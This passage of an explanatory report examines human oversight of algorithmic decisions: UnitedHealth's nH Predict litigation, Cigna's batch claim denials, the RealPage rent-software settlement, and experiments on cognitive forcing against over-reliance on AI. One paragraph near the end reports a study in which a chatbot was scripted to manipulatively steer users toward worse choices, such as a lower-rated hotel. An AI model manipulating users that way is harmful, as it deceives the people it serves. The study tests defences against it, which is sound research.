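The complaint alleges that the company set targets to keep nursing-facility stays within 1% of the days that nH Predict projected, and that it disciplined and fired employees who departed from the projections. It cites a November 2023 article by the health-news outlet STAT for both claims. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, says the target dated from 2023 and appeared in naviHealth's internal documents. The claim about the target is therefore supported by journalism but remains an allegation.

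For a projected stay of 20 days, a 1% margin would be less than five hours, so the target makes sense only as an average over many patients. A coordinator with 50 such patients would have 1,000 projected days in total and could exceed them by 10. One patient who needed an extra two weeks would exceed that allowance unless other patients left early.

The complaint doesn't explain how naviHealth calculated the target. But if it worked roughly like this, the coordinator would be able to disagree with the tool only so much across all their patients, much like the caseworker with K overrides in the homelessness model. Whether Mrs A gets another week could then depend on how quickly the coordinator's other patients recovered, which isn't one of Medicare's criteria.

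UnitedHealth didn't address the 1% figure in its February 2026 filing. It argued that coordinators' performance measures were irrelevant because coordinators can't deny coverage, and that searching thousands of personnel files for disciplinary records would be intrusive and burdensome. It agreed to produce documents to show that doctors' pay didn't depend on how many requests they approved or denied. Those documents would help answer a claim that doctors had a financial reason to deny care, but they wouldn't show what led coordinators to refer a case to a doctor.

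A close match between actual and projected stays would not by itself show that staff were under pressure to follow the projections, because an accurate tool would produce the same match without any pressure. Patients who recovered unusually slowly after the tool made its projection would provide better evidence. If their coverage also usually ended near the projected date, and did so more often after managers introduced the target, the pattern would be hard to attribute to good forecasting.

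### What the court has decided so far

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two contract claims continue. Both depend on whether UnitedHealth kept the promise in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions.

The plaintiffs then asked for internal documents, and magistrate judge Shannon Elkins granted much of the request on 9 March 2026. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) requires the company to hand over:

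- documents on nH Predict's design goals, including whether the company meant it to replace doctors' judgment
- performance, pay and disciplinary records for care coordinators and for the doctors who make recommendations about this care, going back to November 2017
- documents about the savings it expected on this care from buying naviHealth
- its internal AI Review Board's assessments of the tool
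- the names of the coordinators and doctors involved in ending coverage for 300 patients.

Elkins called the coordinators' records "directly relevant", rejecting the company's argument that only the doctors' incentives matter. She didn't require the company to produce the tool's source code, data or rules, so the plaintiffs may learn how managers used the projections without learning exactly how the software calculates them. She also left the main dispute, whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions, for later in the case.

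The answer is probably at least a year away. In May, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to certify a class, which would let them sue on behalf of other members. The case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. The plaintiffs say members overpaid for their plans because they didn't get the review the company had promised. In August, UnitedHealth asked to add a defence based on the "filed-rate" doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026) argues that this request came far too late.

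### The "90% error rate"

News reports about the case often repeat the plaintiffs' claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. The plaintiffs' evidence is that patients who challenge a denial win more than 90% of the time, through internal appeals or before a federal administrative law judge. They make this claim "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for things they think are true but can't yet prove.

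Even if the figure is correct, it describes only the denials that patients appealed. According to the complaint, these are about 0.2% of all denials, but that number comes from a study of a different kind of insurance, the plans people buy on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces. Together, the two figures would mean that patients appealed about 20 of every 10,000 denials, that about 18 of those were shown to be wrong, and that nobody re-examined the remaining 9,980.

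Patients with strong cases, or with relatives who can do the paperwork, may be more likely to appeal, which would make the reversal rate higher than the error rate among all denials. A reversal also doesn't always mean the first decision was wrong, since the patient may have sent in new records. The complaint alleges that UnitedHealth usually gives up or pays when a case reaches a judge, and if that's true, some reversals are business decisions. Measuring the tool's error rate would also require counting the patients whose coverage the company extended and comparing each projection with the care the patient needed.

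Much better figures come from *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) on requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. The 19 insurers reviewed had 29.3 million members, about 86% of all Medicare Advantage members, according to PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026). The insurers denied 12% of requests. Patients and their doctors or facilities appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the appealed denials.

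Out of every 1,000 denials, then, patients appealed about 180 and left the other 820 unappealed. Insurers reversed 171 of the appealed denials and upheld 9. If every reversal corrected a mistake and all the other denials were right, 17% of the denials were wrong. If all 820 unappealed denials were wrong too, the figure would be 99%. The true rate could be anywhere in between, and only a review of a random sample of unappealed denials could narrow the range.

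The inspectors' figures are still good evidence of a problem. The American Hospital Association (AHA) noted that insurers reversed 43% of appealed denials for inpatient rehabilitation and 36% for long-term care hospitals. The much higher rate for nursing-facility requests, 95%, suggests that something was wrong with the first review of those requests in particular. HHS OIG concluded that insurers had initially refused some patients care they needed, and said that the result raised concerns about the denials nobody appealed.

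naviHealth handled half of all the requests and denied 14% of them, compared with 11% where insurers did the work themselves and 9% for other contractors. Insurers reversed 97% of its denials on appeal. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its own appealed denials, according to Becker's' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*, from an association of care providers, blames algorithms for these reversals. But the figures concern admissions, and UnitedHealth says under oath that naviHealth stopped running nH Predict reports for admission requests in May 2023, a year before the inspectors' data. If so, naviHealth's reviewers reached a 97% reversal rate without the tool, and a similar rate in the complaint can't be taken as evidence that the tool caused the errors.

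Admission appeals may also be a poor guide to appeals over ending a stay, where naviHealth does use the tool. Insurers reconsider refused admissions themselves, whereas independent reviewers under contract to Medicare hear appeals from patients already in a facility. Those reviewers rejected several of the plaintiffs' appeals. Glennette Kell won her first appeal in September 2023, but UnitedHealth had sent her a new denial the day before, and she lost the next appeal two weeks later. Darlene Buckner, another plaintiff, won an appeal over admission within a day. Eight plaintiffs are far too few to estimate a success rate, but their cases don't fit the idea that nearly everyone who appeals wins.

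The plaintiffs also cite an October 2024 Senate report, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022. The increase followed the arrival of both nH Predict and naviHealth, which brought its own staff, training and management. The rate also covers rehabilitation and long-term care hospitals, where UnitedHealth says it doesn't use the tool. As with immigration detention, several changes happened together, so the timing can't show how much the software contributed.

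### Cigna's batch denials

In the case against Cigna, another large insurer, nobody disputes that doctors formally approved the denials. Cigna's PxDx system compares the billing code for a test or treatment with a list of diagnoses for which the company considers it justified. If they don't match, the system puts the claim in a queue for a company doctor to deny. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims through the system over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that doctors could submit 50 denials at a time without opening the patients' files.

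Cigna replied that PxDx uses simple code-matching, not AI, and applies mostly to inexpensive procedures. It also said the review takes place after treatment, so it doesn't stop anyone from getting care. Patients may still have to pay the bill. A quick denial could be harmless if a code mismatch always settled the claim, for example if a plan never covered a certain test for a certain condition. But when coverage depends on the patient's medical history, a doctor who doesn't open the file can't know whether the patient is an exception. The signature then shows only that a doctor was present, though that doctor could still be blamed if the denial was wrong.

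On 30 October 2026, members of Cigna plans asked a federal court in California to let them sue on behalf of 3 million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*). The batch denials remain allegations in that case too.

### What the law requires of the reviewer

Medicare's rules already require a physician or another suitable professional, with expertise relevant to the care, to review a Medicare Advantage plan's decision to deny care as medically unnecessary. Since January 2024, the rules have also explicitly required plans to consider the patient's medical history, the treating doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. In February 2024, the agency that runs Medicare told insurers that they could use an algorithm to predict the length of a stay, but that the prediction alone couldn't justify ending it and they had to reassess the patient first.

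California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, has similar requirements for health plans the state regulates. Only a licensed physician or a competent health professional may deny care on grounds of medical necessity. Software must take account of the individual patient's circumstances and can't base its result solely on group data, so a tool that relied entirely on what happened to similar patients might not comply. The law covers algorithms and other software tools as well as AI, so an insurer couldn't avoid it by describing its system as simple code-matching.

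Under an Arizona law that took effect in July 2026, an insurer's medical director must individually review each claim or request before the insurer denies it as medically unnecessary. The director must use independent medical judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. A doctor who denies 50 claims with one click would struggle to argue that they had done this, but spending two minutes on each file might well be enough to comply, and a regulator would have difficulty proving otherwise.

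None of these provisions sets a minimum time for a review or prohibits a target for length of stay. Medicare's rules instead set maximum times, and since January 2026 plans have had to answer most approval requests within seven days and urgent ones within 72 hours. These deadlines protect patients from delay, but they also give an insurer with too few doctors a reason to rush their reviews. The two state laws generally don't apply to Medicare Advantage, because federal law overrides most state regulation of those plans.

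Such laws would be especially hard to apply to coordinators' targets because they regulate the denial itself. A doctor could examine every referred patient carefully, as Arizona requires, while a target determined which patients the coordinators referred and when. The contract in the *Lokken* case may apply more broadly, because it requires both staff and physicians to make decisions "based on the appropriateness of care and services". The plaintiffs could therefore argue that UnitedHealth broke it if coordinators referred patients to meet a target, even if a doctor signed every denial.

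## Rent-setting software: automatic acceptance and the RealPage settlement

RealPage, a Texas company, dominates the American market for software that prices apartments. Landlords can let the software change their rents without anyone clicking a button, whereas even a doctor who denies 50 insurance claims at once has to click one. The US government sued RealPage under antitrust law in August 2024, partly because of how the software handled managers' disagreements with its prices.

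Most of what outsiders know about the software's design comes from the government's complaint, reprinted in the Department of Justice's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025). RealPage settled before trial and admitted nothing, so the descriptions below remain allegations.

### How the software set a rent

RealPage's two main products, YieldStar and its successor AI Revenue Management, covered about 3 million apartments. Every night they calculated a rent for each floor plan, meaning a group of similar apartments in one building:

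1. The software picked nearby buildings with similar apartments and used their signed leases to work out the lowest and highest going rents.
2. It checked whether the building was leasing apartments as fast as forecast, and recommended a new rent if not. It could also recommend one simply because competitors' rents had moved.
3. It estimated how many leases the building would gain or lose at each price, which determined the size of the change.
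4. Once the property manager had entered a rent for the floor plan, the software converted it into a price for each apartment and lease length.

Competitors' confidential data could affect every step. In the last step, many landlords used a setting that raised prices for leases ending when many competing apartments would also be empty. With that setting on, even a manager who overrode every recommendation would have charged rents based partly on competitors' data.

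### Accepting and refusing

Property managers had to review the software's recommended rents by 9:30 each morning. They could accept a recommendation, or refuse it by keeping the previous day's rent or entering a different one. Managers could accept many recommendations at once but had to refuse them one at a time, with "specific business commentary" for each.

RealPage told managers to base their reasons for rejecting a recommended rent on something the model couldn't take into account, such as renovations in the building. That left managers little room to object when they thought the model had mishandled data it did have.

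A pricing advisor then reviewed each refusal. Advisors usually worked for RealPage, though some landlords used their own staff, whom RealPage trained and certified. If the advisor disagreed, the dispute went to the regional manager, who was typically the property manager's boss. The same happened when a property manager wanted to lower a rent that the software recommended raising. A landlord might welcome this check on employees who cut rents too readily, and one client told RealPage that it did. But it also meant that a property manager's boss might hear about any disagreement.

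Automatic acceptance removed even the morning review. By default, it put a recommendation into effect if the rent changed by no more than 3% in a day and 8% in a week. A $2,000 rent could therefore reach $2,160 within a week without anyone approving the new price. Landlords could change these limits or switch the feature off, but RealPage instructed staff in its guidance to confirm that it was on when they set up a new client.

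RealPage also trained advisors to persuade reluctant clients to turn on automatic acceptance with limits of 0%, at which it accepted no changes. The advisor then only had to persuade the client to widen the limits. An internal training document described the eventual aim as limits so wide that clients would "accept all recommendations".

### Limits on price cuts

Other features, which RealPage called guardrails, changed the recommendation before the manager saw it:

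- The software never recommended a rent below the bottom of the competitors' range, but it could recommend one above the top.
- If it predicted too little demand to fill the building, a "revenue protection" mode reduced the number of apartments it aimed to lease. Landlords couldn't turn this off.
- When a floor plan reached its target occupancy, the software recommended the highest rent among competitors, even if some apartments were still empty.
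- When the market weakened, a feature called the governor recommended the recent average rent, even if the model had calculated that a lower one was better.

Revenue protection can make sense for a landlord, because leasing eight apartments at $2,000 a month brings in $16,000, while leasing ten at $1,500 brings in $15,000. But the higher rent leaves two apartments empty, which some landlords didn't want. One complained in June 2023 that "something in your model is broken" because rents weren't falling enough during a busy leasing season.

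The guardrails made the effort required to reject a recommendation matter more, because the software often didn't recommend a rent cut when a manager wanted one to fill empty apartments. The manager then had to override the software, write a reason and perhaps argue with an advisor.

### How often landlords accepted

RealPage counted a recommendation as accepted if the final rent for the floor plan was within 1% of it. By that definition, landlords accepted 40–50% of recommendations for new leases between January 2017 and June 2023. Nearly 60% of final rents were within 2.5% of the recommendation, and more than 85% were within 5%.

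Private lawsuits gave higher numbers. Lieff Cabraser's *Class Action Complaint* (2022) alleged that RealPage told landlords to accept its prices at least 80% of the time, and Saveri Law Firm's *Complaint* (2023) alleged that landlords accepted them 80–90% of the time. Different definitions might explain some of the gap.

RealPage answered that landlords remained free to decide. The government concedes in its complaint that they could refuse recommendations, and by the 1% definition they did so more than half the time, far more often than Polish job counsellors did. But a recommendation can influence even people who often depart from it, as the study of Kentucky's bail judges found.

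The 5% figure, on the other hand, probably exaggerates the software's influence. Suppose yesterday's rent was $2,000 and the software recommends $2,060. A manager who keeps the rent at $2,000 has refused the whole increase but is still within 3% of the recommendation. A better measure is the share of the recommended change that the manager adopted:

(new rent − old rent) / (recommended rent − old rent)

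This is zero for the manager who keeps $2,000 and 75% for one who chooses $2,045, although RealPage would have counted the $2,045 choice as acceptance. The complaint gives no such figures and doesn't separate recommendations that a person accepted from those accepted automatically.

### Why the screen mattered to an antitrust claim

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Competitors don't violate it merely by charging similar prices. Shared software makes the law harder to enforce because prices can align without landlords agreeing with each other.

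Three neighbouring buildings might charge $1,800, $1,900 and $2,000. If demand fell, one landlord would normally cut the rent to attract tenants from the other two. But if all three followed software that never recommended less than the lowest rent in the group, the lowest rent could fall only if a manager overrode the software. Anything that discouraged overrides would therefore also weaken competition. In real markets, however, landlords who didn't use the software could still cut their rents. The two products covered roughly 26–37% of apartments in the ten metropolitan areas that the government listed.

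The government still had to identify an agreement, and it argued that each landlord had made one with RealPage by agreeing to use the software as designed, knowing that competitors used it too. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), which explains the settlement, separates two claims under Section 1. The first was that landlords shared confidential information, which RealPage used to price their competitors' apartments. The second was about aligning prices through the software's design. Automatic acceptance, written reasons and pricing advisors mainly supported the second claim, while the guardrails supported both because they relied on competitors' data. A further claim, that RealPage had monopolised the market for such software, rested mostly on its data.

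Limiting the software to public data would not necessarily have removed its bias against price cuts, and a neutral screen could still have passed on information about competitors.

The case wouldn't have clearly tested whether software alone can align prices, because the complaint also alleges that landlords talked to each other. In 2018, for example, a director at Greystar, one of the country's largest landlords, told a competitor what limits Greystar used for automatic acceptance. RealPage maintained that its use of data had lowered rents, according to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* (2025).

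Landlords can rely too much on rent recommendations, but even a recommendation that is right for the landlord can harm renters because neighbouring landlords are accepting similar ones.

### What the settlement requires

The Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), filed on 24 November 2025, gave RealPage 180 days from a preliminary court order to make most of the design changes:

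| Feature | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Automatic acceptance | Each user must set the limits. |
| Refusing a recommendation | The software may not prohibit, discourage or impede it. |
| Lowest recommended rent | Users must be able to let recommendations fall below the competitors' range as far as they can rise above it. |
| Revenue protection | The software may not reduce the target number of leases, except for rounding. |
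| Full floor plans | Recommendations may use only the building's own information. |
| Governor | Limits on increases and cuts must be equal, and the user sets them. |

The settlement also bars RealPage from rewarding landlords for accepting recommendations, or its own staff for getting them to accept. Pricing advisors can still discuss rents with a client, but they can't use other landlords' confidential data to do so. With narrow exceptions, the software can't use such data to generate a rent. RealPage can train its models on some of this data if it is at least 12 months old and doesn't come from active leases.

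A court-appointed monitor, whom the government selects and RealPage pays, will check compliance for three years, and the government can extend this by up to 18 months. The monitor can inspect the software's code. The judgment lasts seven years, though the government can end it after four.

RealPage pays no damages under the settlement (Fortune, 2025). The Real Deal's *RealPage settles DOJ antitrust suit* (2025) described the required changes to RealPage's platform as already in place, so the company may have made at least some of them before settling.

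### What has happened since

The court has entered the judgment. *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026) reported the judge's approval on 19 May 2026, and a Department of Justice (2026) filing from July refers to the judgment as "entered". Eight people or organisations sent comments, and the government still supported the settlement after considering them, according to the Department of Justice's *United States et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2026). One critic, the American Antitrust Institute, questioned whether the settlement would stop RealPage from acting as an "algorithmic cartel manager".

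The approval settled only the federal government's claims against RealPage. North Carolina's own case was still active in May, according to WSOC-TV. Several landlords have settled separately. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina's *Final Judgment* (2026) resolved the federal claims against Greystar in March. Greystar also agreed to pay nine states $7 million, according to Courthouse News. MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026) reports that another landlord, LivCor, also settled with nine states for $7 million. In July the federal government filed a proposed settlement with a third landlord, Willow Bridge.

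### Whether managers will decide for themselves

The judgment removes the clearest bias from the recommendations and should make it easier for a manager to refuse one. But a manager with a dozen rents to review before 9:30 may still accept every recommendation. Defaults had lasting effects on prescribing even though doctors could change them by typing a number.

Automatic acceptance also remains legal. The judgment sets no maximum for the limits, so a landlord can choose wide ones once and never review a rent again. Users who have to enter their own limits may type the old 3% and 8%.

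Managers may also still have to give written reasons for refusing a recommendation. The judgment explicitly lets landlords use the software to record those reasons. If RealPage required them, that would probably count as impeding refusals, but the judgment does not restrict how a landlord supervises its employees. A landlord's head office could therefore require its managers to explain refusals, or set acceptance targets much like those that UnitedHealth's staff allegedly faced.

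The limits on data may do more for competition than the new screen, because accepting a rent based on the building's own vacancies and public listings is much less troubling than accepting one based on competitors' confidential leases. Rents could still move together to some extent, since landlords would still use models trained on pooled data, and those models might respond similarly to market changes.

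Acceptance rates won't show whether managers have become more independent, because the recommendations have changed too. If the software now recommends rent cuts that managers once had to argue for, acceptance could rise even if managers are judging more freely.

RealPage's logs would be more informative if they recorded the old, recommended and final rents, and whether a person or the automatic setting approved each change. The monitor could then calculate the share of each recommended change that managers adopted, separately for increases and cuts. If the effort of refusing recommendations had deterred managers, they should now adopt a smaller share of the increases, especially in buildings with many empty apartments. The logs could also show how many landlords use automatic acceptance and whether they chose different limits.

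Rents could also show whether the redesign changed managers' decisions. If one building unexpectedly loses tenants, an independent manager should be more willing to lower its rent even when neighbouring rents hold steady. Researchers could compare how often such cuts happened before and after the redesign, and do the same for buildings that use other software, since a local slump would affect both groups. They would still struggle to separate the effects of the new screen from those of the new data rules, unless RealPage introduced them at different times.

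The public may not see most of this evidence. The judgment keeps the monitor's reports confidential except in legal proceedings or where the law requires disclosure. Outsiders can follow advertised rents, but they can't tell from those what the software recommended or whether anyone looked at the recommendation.

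## Experiments that make people judge before they see the AI's answer

RealPage's settlement makes it easier for a property manager to refuse a recommended rent, but that helps only managers who have their own view of the right rent. Designers use cognitive forcing so that operators form their own view before accepting the software's answer, often by changing when that answer appears. An influential 2021 experiment suggested that this reduces over-reliance, but later results, including one with physicians in November 2026, have been much less encouraging.

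### How forcing is supposed to work

The technique comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt people before they act on a first impression. Psychologists distinguish fast, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. Fast thinking handles most daily decisions well, and experts rely on it too. But when people think fast with an AI adviser, they tend to form a general rule, such as "this system is usually right", and apply it without examining each output. Forcing is meant to interrupt that shortcut.

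It has four main forms:

- Answer first. The operator records a decision, then sees the AI's answer and can revise the decision.
- Wait. The software holds back its answer for a fixed time.
- Ask for the advice. Nothing appears until the operator requests it.
- See only part. The software shows some of its solution or reasoning, and the operator has to work out the rest.

Answering first should protect people against *anchoring*, in which an early number or verdict pulls later judgment toward it. It also shows operators when they disagree with the tool, which is a cue to look again. Delaying the AI's answer gives people time to form a hypothesis, though they may spend that time on something else. Letting people request the AI's advice could make them more receptive, because people can resist unsolicited advice that contradicts their first idea.

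People who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's may then defend their own. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians frequently dismiss accurate AI suggestions in favour of their own initial impressions. Requiring people to judge first could therefore replace some over-reliance on AI with under-reliance, so experiments have to measure both.

### The meal experiment

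*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of these forms on 199 online workers. For each photograph of a meal, participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something low in carbohydrate but similar in flavour. They made both choices from lists of about ten.

A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to replace in 75% of meals. In the others, it failed to detect that ingredient in the photograph and suggested replacing one that contained little carbohydrate. Some participants had no AI, while others saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. The rest saw the same information only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button.

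| | No AI | Shown immediately | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance by a quarter and more than tripled the share of correct choices when the AI was wrong. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly. But on the meals the AI got wrong, people with no AI still did far better than the forcing groups, so forcing removed only part of the harm done by bad advice.

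Overall accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that forcing also made some decisions worse. The AI was wrong about a quarter of the meals, so a gain of 19 percentage points on those should have raised overall accuracy by almost 5 points, but it rose by only 1. A rough estimate from the adjusted averages is that, when the AI was right, participants chose correctly about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it. The 5-point loss could be due to chance, but it is what one would expect if forcing makes people more suspicious of good advice as well as bad.

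The evidence for the best-known finding, that people disliked the designs that worked best, is mostly correlational. Participants who liked or trusted the system they had used did worse when the AI was wrong, and those who found the task difficult did better. A person who trusts the AI will probably both enjoy using it and follow its mistakes, so these correlations don't show that staff would reject a forcing design. When participants rated on a five-point scale whether they would like to use the system frequently, the forcing designs averaged 3.62 and the others 3.78, which isn't a significant difference, though participants did find the forcing designs more complex.

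Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes a commentator, Riva, who expects professionals in fields such as health care and law to tolerate this kind of friction better than consumers do.

Forcing also seemed to help people more if they scored high on *need for cognition*, psychologists' term for how much a person enjoys mental effort. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of high scorers who got both choices right from 2% to 11%. The share of low scorers rose from 3% to 6%, an increase that could be due to chance. But on the first choice alone, both groups improved by about the same amount. Cau (2025) found no significant difference in accuracy between high and low scorers in a loan-approval task, so an employer would have little basis for choosing reviewers by this trait.

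### Physicians and a failing AI

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested the answer-first design by asking 48 physicians to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They randomly split the physicians into two groups of 24. One group saw the AI's verdict before hearing each recording. The other listened, gave a verdict and a confidence rating, and only then saw the AI's verdict. The second group could replay the recording and change their answers.

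The researchers told everyone that the AI had scored 96% in validation, but they had scripted its verdicts to become less accurate. It judged nine of the first ten recordings correctly, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last block, the sound and the graphs on the screen also came from different recordings, another clue that something had broken.

Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. By the last block, the AI's verdict was always wrong, and only two verdicts were possible, so every mistake there meant agreeing with the AI. Physicians who judged first got 52% right in that block, close to chance, while those who saw the AI's verdict first got 65%, although the researchers had expected judging first to help.

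The physicians could still recognise an abnormal heart sound. In the group that judged first, the answers they gave before seeing the AI's verdict stayed about equally accurate throughout. Accuracy with the AI fell below that unaided level after the first block, so some physicians must have changed a right answer to a wrong one. They also did not improve on the AI while it was working well, scoring 81% in the first block compared with the AI's 90%.

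After the experiment, only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed a decline.

Deferring to the AI made sense for anyone who believed the validation figure, as it did with the 99% accurate tool discussed earlier. Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time unaided, the AI is right 96% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 22 of every 100 recordings, and the AI will be right on about 19 of those.

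The physicians should have been able to tell from the number of disagreements that something was wrong with the AI. If an AI is always wrong, the same physician would disagree with it about eight recordings in ten instead of about two. But the procedure never told physicians whether they or the AI had been right, and they lost confidence in themselves sooner than they lost trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the physicians questioned their own judgment rather than the system.

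A computer could easily have counted the disagreements, which is another reason to record first judgments. Even if they don't help the person who makes them, they let a hospital monitor the disagreement rate. Schlicker and colleagues also think hospitals and developers may be better placed than a busy physician to detect a malfunction.

### How much weight the heart-sound study can bear

The study's least certain result is that judging first made things worse. The gap in the last block was 12.5 points, but each group had only 24 people and their scores varied widely. A rough 95% interval, calculated from the published standard deviations, runs from a 2-point advantage for judging first to a 27-point disadvantage. The two groups' accuracy changed in significantly different ways over the four blocks, but their averages over the whole experiment were similar. The study is therefore good evidence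 against a large benefit when the AI fails completely, but only weak evidence of harm.

The term "physicians" is also loose, since 18 of the 48 participants were final-year medical students. Another 19 were residents, and 11 were experienced doctors. The researchers found no difference by experience, but with so few experienced doctors they could easily have missed one.

The AI failed unusually abruptly, going from 90% to zero within 40 recordings, always in the same order, whereas a real fault might make it miss one kind of murmur at one clinic. The result is more worrying because a total collapse should be easier to spot than a subtle fault. But physicians in a clinic would have months to notice, with colleagues and the patient's other symptoms to help them. The mismatched graphs also make the result harder to interpret, because a physician who noticed them might have stopped trusting the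 recording instead of the AI.

### Three more settings

In an experiment by Vejandla and colleagues, cited in *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026), 373 participants made decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs again failed to reduce the bias that came from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition, meaning those less inclined to enjoy effortful thinking. Bias may be harder to catch than the meal AI's mistakes, because each biased recommendation can look plausible and the problem may be visible only across many cases.

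Changing the form of the advice worked better in a similar setting. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* reports an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical or police help to people in a mental-health crisis. Their decisions were unbiased without AI. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the AI gave descriptive flags instead of a recommendation, their decisions stayed unbiased. An agency worried about biased recommendations could therefore consider removing them before adding a step that makes people think about them.

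Poonsiriwong and colleagues ran their own trial, in which 150 people planned a trip and prepared a presentation with a chatbot scripted to steer them, for example towards a lower-rated hotel. Participants with no protection followed 71.7% of these recommendations. A separate program that warned people as the manipulation happened reduced this to 53.7%. When people also had to type a response to the warning, the figure was 63.0%, which didn't differ significantly from either of the others. With 30 people in each group, the results don't establish that typing made the warning less effective, but they give no reason to think typing helped.

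The most favourable recent result comes from a study of writing tasks. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five tasks, such as summarising product reviews or tidying up the minutes of a council meeting. For each task, an AI produced a plan and a draft that followed it. Participants rated how ready the output was, completed a forcing exercise, and rated it again.

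One group had to pick a step in the plan and identify what the AI must have assumed in choosing it. A second group had to say which step was most critical and what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both exercises, and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

The question about assumptions reduced over-reliance most, and it didn't make the work more mentally demanding. Doing both exercises brought no further benefit and may have been worse. Yet participants thought the "what if" question was more helpful, so an agency that chose a design based on staff preference could end up with one that reduces over-reliance less.

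Participants did these exercises after seeing the AI's work, so the exercises tested a different mechanism from answering first. A question about assumptions directs people to a part of the plan that might be wrong, which a delay or a request for their own answer doesn't do.

### Explanations as the rival remedy

The earlier review of automation bias found that explanations often make people more accepting of an AI's answers without making them more accurate. Designers had hoped for years that explanations would solve over-reliance by letting people see when an AI's reasoning was poor. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in five studies with 731 participants, found that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone.

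Whether an output is worth checking depends partly on how long the check takes. Suppose a reviewer thinks 5% of a tool's outputs are wrong, and would spend up to an hour to avoid missing an error. Checking one output is then worth at most 3 minutes (5% of 60). If the reviewer has to work through the whole file, which takes 15 minutes, it makes sense to accept the output unchecked. The same is true if the tool gives an explanation that takes 10 minutes to follow. A link to the relevant payslip, which takes one minute to read, would make checking worthwhile.

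The calculation uses the consequences of an error for the reviewer, which may be much less serious than those for the applicant. An agency could raise reviewers' stake by rewarding them for catching errors, or it could make checking easier. Forcing does neither, and it takes up some of the reviewer's time without ensuring that the reviewer spends it checking.

The research assistant for default judgments, described earlier, probably helped because its citations were quick to verify. The heart-sound system displayed each recording as two kinds of graph, but looking for a murmur in a graph also requires a diagnosis, so using the graphs to check the system's answer was no easier than listening to the recording.

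People may not make even an easy check. The meal AI listed the ingredients it had recognised, so participants could find any it had missed by comparing the list with the photograph. But its explanation drew attention to the carbohydrate and flavour of each proposed replacement, and those details could be accurate even when the AI had overlooked the rice. In such cases, participants who saw the explanation from the start chose the right ingredient only 8% of the time. The experiment had no group that saw suggestions without explanations, so it can't show whether the explanations made people's choices worse.

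Showing people only part of the AI's answer is a compromise between forcing them to judge first and explaining the answer. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a 2025 study by de Jong and colleagues in which partial solutions reduced reliance on incorrect answers compared with no explanation, but less than complete solutions did. This result counts against the theory that people benefit from having to fill in the gaps. Complete solutions may be easier to check, which could explain the difference.

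### Why the results differ

The three main experiments differ in several ways at once:

| | Meals | Heart sounds | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Online workers | Physicians and final-year students | Online participants |
| Wrong AI outputs | 25% | 10%, rising to 100% | 3 of 5 |
| Forcing step | Before the AI's answer | Before the AI's answer | After the AI's answer |
| Evidence for checking | Photograph | Recording | Source text |
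| Over-reliance with forcing | Lower | No improvement | Lower with one design |

Expertise wasn't enough to keep the heart-sound physicians from giving up their own judgments for bad advice, though it ought to help, because experts have better judgments to fall back on. There is little evidence about experts either way. Of the 22 studies of reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices. They coded the effect of the studies' interventions on appropriate reliance as positive in seven, negative in five and not explicit in six, which gives little support for a general remedy.

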